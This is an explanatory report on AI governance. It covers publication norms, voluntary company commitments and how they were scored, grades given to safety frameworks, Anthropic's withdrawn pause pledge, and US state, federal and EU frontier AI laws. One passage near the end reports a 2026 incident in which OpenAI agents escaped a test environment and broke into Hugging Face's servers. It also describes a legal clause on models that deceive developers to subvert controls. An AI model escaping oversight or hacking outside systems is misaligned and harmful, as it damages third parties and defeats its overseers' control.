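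Authors were less convinced that the statements mattered. In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the statements entirely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the organisers also said little publicly about the ethical rejections. Other authors could therefore learn little from them about what would make a paper unacceptable.

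The separate statement lasted one year. In 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist that still covers negative effects, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021). The ethics review, which could affect whether a paper appeared, grew and became a regular part of the conference. In 2021 reviewers flagged 52 papers over inappropriate applications or effects and 51 over privacy and security, according to NeurIPS's published count.

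### What researchers said they would accept

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers about publication norms. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, another leading conference, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. It ran in September and October 2019, between the last two releases of GPT-2, when publication norms were in the news.

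A majority of respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning serious and informed discussion of the ethical implications before publishing, but only 20% agreed strongly. Respondents thought that the results and the description of the methods should almost always be public. They would encourage researchers to share code, training data and the trained model, but not require it. While 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of the methods every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model.

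Although their field is known for openness, most respondents to a survey by Zhang and colleagues held views that were compatible with withholding a model's weights, but not with hiding how the model worked. The survey found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on what to share, although academics were more likely to respond. Because it measured opinions, it doesn't show whether researchers would delay their own papers, which is harder than agreeing that institutions should review papers.

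### How a pre-publication review works

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, set out the decisions that a field has to make about publication. Their analysis and the earlier cases suggest four steps for a laboratory or journal that wants to run a review:

1. **Flag the work.** An author, reviewer or editor identifies a paper that people could misuse. It helps to do this before the research starts, as ethics boards do for experiments on people, because by the time of publication the results may already have spread.
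2. **Assess the misuse.** Reviewers ask who would want to use the result, what skills and resources they would need, and whether it would be worth their while. They also consider whether another group is about to publish the same thing.
3. **Choose what to release, when and to whom.** A laboratory can publish its method without the trained model, wait until defences are ready, or give the full version only to selected researchers.
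4. **Record the decision and revisit it.** Someone other than the author should have the final say. A dated record protects the author's claim to be first, and a date for reconsideration stops a delay from becoming permanent by default.

The fourth step matters most for junior researchers, whose careers depend on publications. Szilard saw this in 1939 and proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back papers.

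The main difficulty is that malicious users often need the same details that honest colleagues need to check the work. Open publication would have exposed the German mistake about carbon, which shows both why science normally benefits from openness and why secrecy was so valuable in wartime. If an AI company withholds a model, saying it is dangerous, outsiders can't easily test whether that is true or whether the company's real motive is commercial.

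Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most disagreement to differing beliefs about how serious the misuse would be, whether holding back would prevent it, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Someone who expects a rival to publish next month will see little point in waiting. But people may want to practise restraint on harmless models if they expect much more capable ones, which was part of OpenAI's reason for finishing its staged release. Whittlestone and Ovadya also warn that secrecy can concentrate control over AI in a few rich laboratories and countries.

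Selective access partly resolves the conflict between withholding a model and letting outsiders check claims about it. OpenAI let four research organisations study the unreleased GPT-2, so people outside the company could examine its claims. But OpenAI chose the organisations, and a review is more credible if an independent body selects the testers and they are free to publish what they find.

### Whether the norms reach frontier companies

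Loke (2021), in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for cases in which private actors had tried to limit a technology's dangers to other people with little help from government, and found that they were rare. From 20 leads, Loke studied six cases in detail, including the 1939 physicists and Asilomar, and identified five conditions that seemed to make such efforts more likely. The most successful had nearly all five, but Loke cautions that the effect of one condition can't be separated from another using six cases, several of them from biotechnology.

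The risk has to be salient for rules set by scientists to gain support. Szilard's campaign gained support as war approached, while an effort in nanotechnology had no comparable events and failed. After the incidents of 2026, the risk from frontier AI is salient for cybersecurity, but less clearly so for biological weapons.

The threat of regulation also helps scientists' rules hold up. Many biologists supported Asilomar because they wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders. AI companies face a stronger threat, with statutes already in force in Europe and some American states. Norms can't prevent laws that already exist, so the incentive there is to shape how officials apply them. The US federal government still relies mostly on promises, so companies still have a reason to adopt norms that might forestall federal law.

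Agreement is easier in small fields. When makers of synthetic DNA adopted standards for screening orders, four companies held 80% of the market. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, but its companies compete much harder than the biologists of 1975 did, and developers who catch up later may not have joined any agreement.

Frontier AI differs most from the successful cases on the fourth condition, support from gatekeepers. Journal editors could keep a fission paper out of print and the NIH could stop a grant, but a frontier company can release a model without a journal or a research grant. Its large customers and its suppliers of chips and cloud computing have some leverage. Pharmaceutical companies pressed the DNA makers to screen their orders, and banks or hospitals could similarly refuse to buy a model that no outsider had tested.

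The last condition is having respected scientists, and AI meets it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award, leads the *International AI Safety Report*. AI researchers are divided, as the biologists were when James Watson and two pioneers of recombinant DNA voted against the Asilomar recommendations. A more important difference is that the scientists at Asilomar could mostly decide what happened in their own laboratories. A researcher at an AI company can object or resign, but managers decide whether to release the model.

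Loke also found that governments usually stepped in after the first voluntary effort. The United States required secrecy about nuclear research by law in 1946, and the NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations. Government involvement doesn't always make the rules stricter. The government's document on synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

Conference rules apply to frontier companies only when their staff submit papers. They don't cover a model that a company uses internally or launches as a product. Anthropic needed no conference's or journal's approval to withhold its Mythos model from general release in 2026, and it would have needed none to release it. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their weights and training methods secret, so they lose little by following a norm of caution about publishing these. They have much less reason to accept a norm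 that would let outsiders check their work, and scientific institutions have no equivalent of the NIH's grants to make them accept it.

Biologists may have more influence over what frontier models learn, since a developer can't train on a dataset that its owners never release. Journals and archives could restrict the most hazardous data to approved researchers and continue to publish the rest. But Loke judges that biology journals had low to moderate success in restricting dangerous publications between 2001 and 2011, and new restrictions would not remove the copies that developers already hold.

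## How company promises have held up

A company can release a frontier model without a journal's approval or a grant, so governments have asked companies to promise restraint. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

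The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Anyone judging a promise can use the same method.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits access to staff who need it.

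They then collected what each company had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, model cards and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks and press reports, so the evidence about each company was limited to what it had chosen to publish.

Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately and recorded a quotation to support it. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and its overall score is the percentage of points it earned.

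The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments differed even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
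| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment. The higher one, 23%, matches its tables, which show Palantir meeting all three indicators. The lower one matches its text, which lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero.

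The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fit the commitments. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway. To show that a promise changed a company's conduct, someone would have to compare its practices before and after it signed.

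### What a score can prove

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. It doesn't prove the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats, for example, but it may have had a programme that it didn't describe.

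A point is also weaker evidence of a kept promise than it seems. All 16 companies earned one for joining a forum on safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Half the companies had no models that produced audio or images, yet they received full scores for marking such content. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

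Recording a promise as kept, broken or unknown is better than recording only whether the company kept it. To call it broken, an investigator needs evidence that the company did something it had ruled out or failed to do something by a stated date.

The investigator also has to check that the promise applied. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company could skip the promised tests on a weaker model without breaking its promise. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

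It can also be unclear how long a promise lasts. The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 whether they still would. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

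### Rewriting a vague promise

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state a specific goal and what would count as meeting it. They also recommend that it apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and that it let the public verify what the companies did.

One of the 2023 promises was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who try to prevent harmful uses of a product. Almost any company could claim to have kept it. Wang and colleagues had to devise their own test, which was whether a company named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. A version that followed the three recommendations might read:

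> Each company that offers its own general-purpose model to the public will name a trust and safety team and give the team's head the power to delay a release. Within six months, and every year after that, the company will publish the team's size, how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed.

This version specifies a power that the team must have and excludes companies that only build products on other developers' models. The duty to publish makes the most difference, because an outsider could record a company that published nothing as having broken its promise, rather than recording the result as unknown. The figures could still mislead if managers pressed the team to approve everything, which only someone with access to the company could discover.

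### Grading the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They came from a wider range of countries than the 2023 signatories and included Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The commitments covered risk management, accountability and transparency, and centered on the safety framework.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published. They worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups:

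| Group | What the criteria ask | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How does the company look for known and unknown dangers? | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk will it accept, and how will it measure that? | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards will it use, and how will it check them? | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what does the public learn? | 20% | 75% |

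Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall (last column). That is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, without waiting for new science.

All twelve did badly at defining how much risk they would accept. In a mature industry, a company might state the highest probability it will tolerate for an accident of a given severity, then choose a measurable warning sign and specify the safeguards it must have in place once that sign appears. The AI companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead, and nobody can show that a company exceeded an acceptable risk if the company decides what is acceptable.

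Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing to get worse. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The grades also measure something different from the White House scores, so Anthropic could get 80% from Wang and colleagues for showing that it had done fairly modest things and 34% from SaferAI for how strictly its framework bound it.

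Some companies had weakened their frameworks in revisions without clearly explaining why, according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic made a much larger change a few months later and explained it at length.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy made conditional promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards. If it couldn't introduce them in time, it would pause training or delay the release.

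Anthropic made smaller adjustments first. In October 2024 it reported some of its own lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

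In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, the tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers.

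Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy put staff under great pressure to conclude that no model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Declaring that one had would have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky didn't think staff had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. This is a good reason to distrust any promise that gives a company both a burdensome duty and the job of deciding when it applies. It could equally be a reason to keep the duty and have someone else decide.

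Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
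- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

It also introduced regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

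Critics answered that people had relied on the old promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collected statements by Anthropic's staff that treated it as firm. When a sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic quoted its words "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, another critic, thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable. On this view, Anthropic gained goodwill from a promise it was never going to keep, and its next promises deserve less trust.

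Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and from the second version on, a footnote also let it lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund accept that the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But they find that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and failed to correct it.

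The new policy also starts from weaker future safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and because they preferred an honest revision to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also concluded that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

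Anthropic did not break this promise, but withdrew it before having to honour it. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. The difference between withdrawing a promise and breaking it may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on one, because a company that can rewrite its promise can do so just before keeping it becomes difficult.

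### Joint promises and antitrust law

If no company can pause alone without losing too much ground to competitors, companies could agree to pause together. In the United States, such an agreement could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to restrict output much like price-fixing. If two companies agreed to hold back new models for three months, their customers would go without a better product, and neither company would have to fear losing them to the other.

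A concern for safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that such objections to competition were a matter for Congress.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements alone are weak evidence of one. Companies are also generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would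 limit competition between them. The suit could still make companies more cautious about meeting to discuss safety.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Who is right depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a method of testing for biological risks doesn't usually restrict what anyone can sell, but agreeing on release dates or limits to training does.

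When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With an exemption, companies could use talks about safety to protect themselves from competition. Guidance could clarify which conversations are legally safe, but it wouldn't make a joint pause legal.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay avoid part of this problem. A company that reads what its rivals publish and decides on its own to match their safeguards has made no agreement with them. But rivals may not publish enough for it to know what those safeguards are. A law that made every developer wait would be legally safer and wouldn't depend on guesses about rivals' safeguards. A coordinated slowdown is therefore one of the practices least suited to a voluntary norm.

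### The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which commits them to controls and audits but not to slowing down. The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who must do the checking inside each company. It is also better targeted, because it has six signatories rather than 16.

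The companies promise "robust" controls, but the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common testing method. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies assessing only their own work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

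Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for some of the steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These make the promise easier to check:

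| Step | Date | What an outsider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, fee and terms of access |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The standards |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The committee's members and the date of its meeting |

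The companies agreed only that they "will aim to" meet the date for the last step. The first deadlines are more than three weeks away, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept or broken any of these promises. A company could also take all four steps and reveal very little, because under the accord the auditors report their findings to the board committee rather than to the public. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' pledge to carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them. Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies keep that pledge only if the companies publish more than they have promised to.

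### Promises as trials for law

The best defence of voluntary promises is that they let companies try out methods that lawmakers can later require. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies before joining Anthropic, describes this as one of their original aims. Even without ironclad promises, regulators would find it easier to require a safeguard that several companies had adopted or agreed was important.

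This has partly worked. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. When lawmakers in California and elsewhere later required such frameworks, they could see from existing documents what companies were able to produce, instead of designing the whole requirement from nothing.

Promises can also change what happens inside a company. Anthropic developed filters that check both users' requests and its models' answers, to stop users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky recalls that this took cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and believes that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved as much without something like the policy. He is an insider who helped to run the policy, and he remains unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort. His account is still plausible, because staff can point to a published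 goal when a colleague wants to delay the work, much as employees elsewhere point to legal risk.

But lawmakers have copied company promises selectively. They require developers to write and publish a framework, which companies had already shown they could do. According to Karnofsky, by February 2026 lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. Karnofsky also observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what none of them does. If that is right, a company that abandons a demanding promise makes it less likely that a law will require the same of all developers. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would leave lawmakers with even fewer demanding practices to copy.

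## Writing a legal duty that works

Lawmakers who turn a company practice into a legal duty have to decide whom it covers, what it requires, how much detail to put in the statute, what companies must report and how soon, and what the penalty is for a breach. They have now made these choices several times. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would override parts of the state laws.

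### Whom to cover

SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York uses the same threshold. The AI Act covers all general-purpose models, but it presumes that those trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties.

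Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training computation:

> training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

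> 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

and for one with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens it is

> 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The larger model is over California's line. The smaller one isn't, although it exceeds the European line more than three times over.

The formula estimates only pre-training compute. SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model.

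Computation alone would put the same duties on a university consortium and on the richest company in the industry, so most drafters add a test of size. In California, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text of July, has three tiers and looks at spending as well as revenue:

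| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | A published safety framework; registration; a yearly compliance audit; regular reports on the risks of internal use |
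| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and spares start-ups.

Three invented developers show how much the choice of test matters. All three offer their models in Europe.

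| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for largest model | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | $2 billion | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Revenue, past 36 months | $5 billion | $150 million | $35 billion |
| AI spending, past 36 months | $3 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| **California** | Not covered | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| **EU** | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
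| **FRONTIER Act** | Not covered | Large | Very large |

New York and Illinois also reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. C would have to report incidents to New York within 72 hours and, under Illinois law, hire an outside auditor every year. A is below New York's computation threshold.

B has spent $4 billion on AI, but California doesn't require it to write a safety framework because it hasn't sold much yet. The federal bill covers B because of its spending. But if B had no revenue, it would drop to the lowest tier, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. Joining the two tests with "or" would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

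### Why computation is a poor measure of risk

Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model above used 100 billion at a time, its training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. It would fall below SB 53's threshold and only just cross the European one, though it might be about as capable. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The models Ansari describes, which compute for longer when they answer, add to the problem. A specialised model of proteins or viruses could be dangerous after far less training than a general chatbot needs.

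Drafters keep using computation because developers can easily calculate the figure before training starts, and the cost of reaching 10^26 operations keeps most small laboratories out. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to judge possible replacements by whether they are simple, let developers know early whether they are covered, and allow outsiders to verify the answer. Computation does badly on the last criterion because the records belong to the developer.

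The alternatives also have drawbacks. A threshold based on tested abilities tracks the danger most closely, but a model can't be tested until it exists, and the developer may influence how thorough the testing is. Revenue and spending are easy to check in audited accounts but are poor indicators of what a model can do. The number of users indicates how many people a faulty product might affect, but a threshold based on it misses models that a company uses only internally. A regulator could also designate models one at a time, as the European Commission can, which is flexible but requires expert staff and leaves companies less certain whether the duty will apply to them.

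A sensible compromise would use a low computation threshold as a screen. For example, every developer above 10^25 would run a short set of tests, and the results would decide whether the heavier duties applied. A would then have to show that its model lacked dangerous abilities, whereas California now requires nothing of it. The tests would take some of A's staff time, and a public body would have to decide which tests count.

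Someone also needs the power to move the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. That is odd, because the bill also requires this official to take account of more efficient algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to produce a dangerous model. As drafted, the official couldn't extend the law to dangerous models that fall below the existing thresholds.

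### What to demand, and where to put the detail

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must explain how it defines a dangerous capability, but may set the threshold at any level it chooses.

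This makes a company's published promises enforceable, but they can still be weak. A framework full of phrases such as "may consider" would still cover the required topics. A company breaks the law if it ignores its framework, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule permits changes such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause.

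The law also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model. A small frontier developer such as B must include a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. B could publish all of that without mentioning danger. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

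Both of the main policy reviews of these laws defend starting modestly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three states and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but want California to go further by building up its capacity to evaluate models, ensuring the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. Some of the people behind their report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but those jobs are worth bearing in mind.

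Industry was divided over SB 53 while the bill was before the legislature. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported it, the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other trade groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The bill required something Anthropic already did, so it added little burden for the company and obliged its rivals to do the same.

The EU's AI Act requires more than SB 53, but it states its duties briefly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain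 adequate cybersecurity. SB 53 does not directly impose a duty to reduce risk. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. This would address the weakness of the California model, which lets a company satisfy the law with a framework that commits it to nothing. But the law's strength would depend on who holds the office, because an Under Secretary who dislikes regulation could set very low minimums and still comply with the statute. Congress could guard against this by putting a few requirements in the bill itself, for example that every framework must state in measurable terms which test result would stop a release.

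Companies will want to keep parts of these documents secret, sometimes for good reason. SB 53 allows them to remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The federal bill also requires them to send the full version to the Under Secretary. This matters because it lets an official notice when a company has hidden an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

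### What to report, and how soon

Legislatures have chosen quite different deadlines for reporting incidents:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
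| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Companies can file a short notice early, when others may still be able to limit the damage, and correct any errors later. SB 53 expressly allows amended reports. When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The federal bill's 72 hours would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company couldn't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate.

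The definition of an incident matters more than either. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. But a warning is most useful soon after a theft, when the thief is unlikely to have hurt anyone yet. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition, so any theft of weights and any loss of control would be reportable.

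A test case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If nobody suffered bodily injury, California's loss-of-control clause did not apply. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed both conditions. Under the federal wording, the loss of control would be enough.

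A narrow definition could help regulators notice serious incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If every developer reported every such event within three days, a small state office could easily overlook the serious ones. Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main decisions California faces. A law could require urgent reports of thefts, break-ins and injuries, and a monthly list of everything else. The list would show whether minor failures were becoming more common.

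The public sees little of this information at first. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the summary to the office every three months, "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The federal bill would allow a different schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed.

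Officials are unlikely to learn of an incident that a company conceals unless an employee tells them. SB 53 therefore forbids frontier developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

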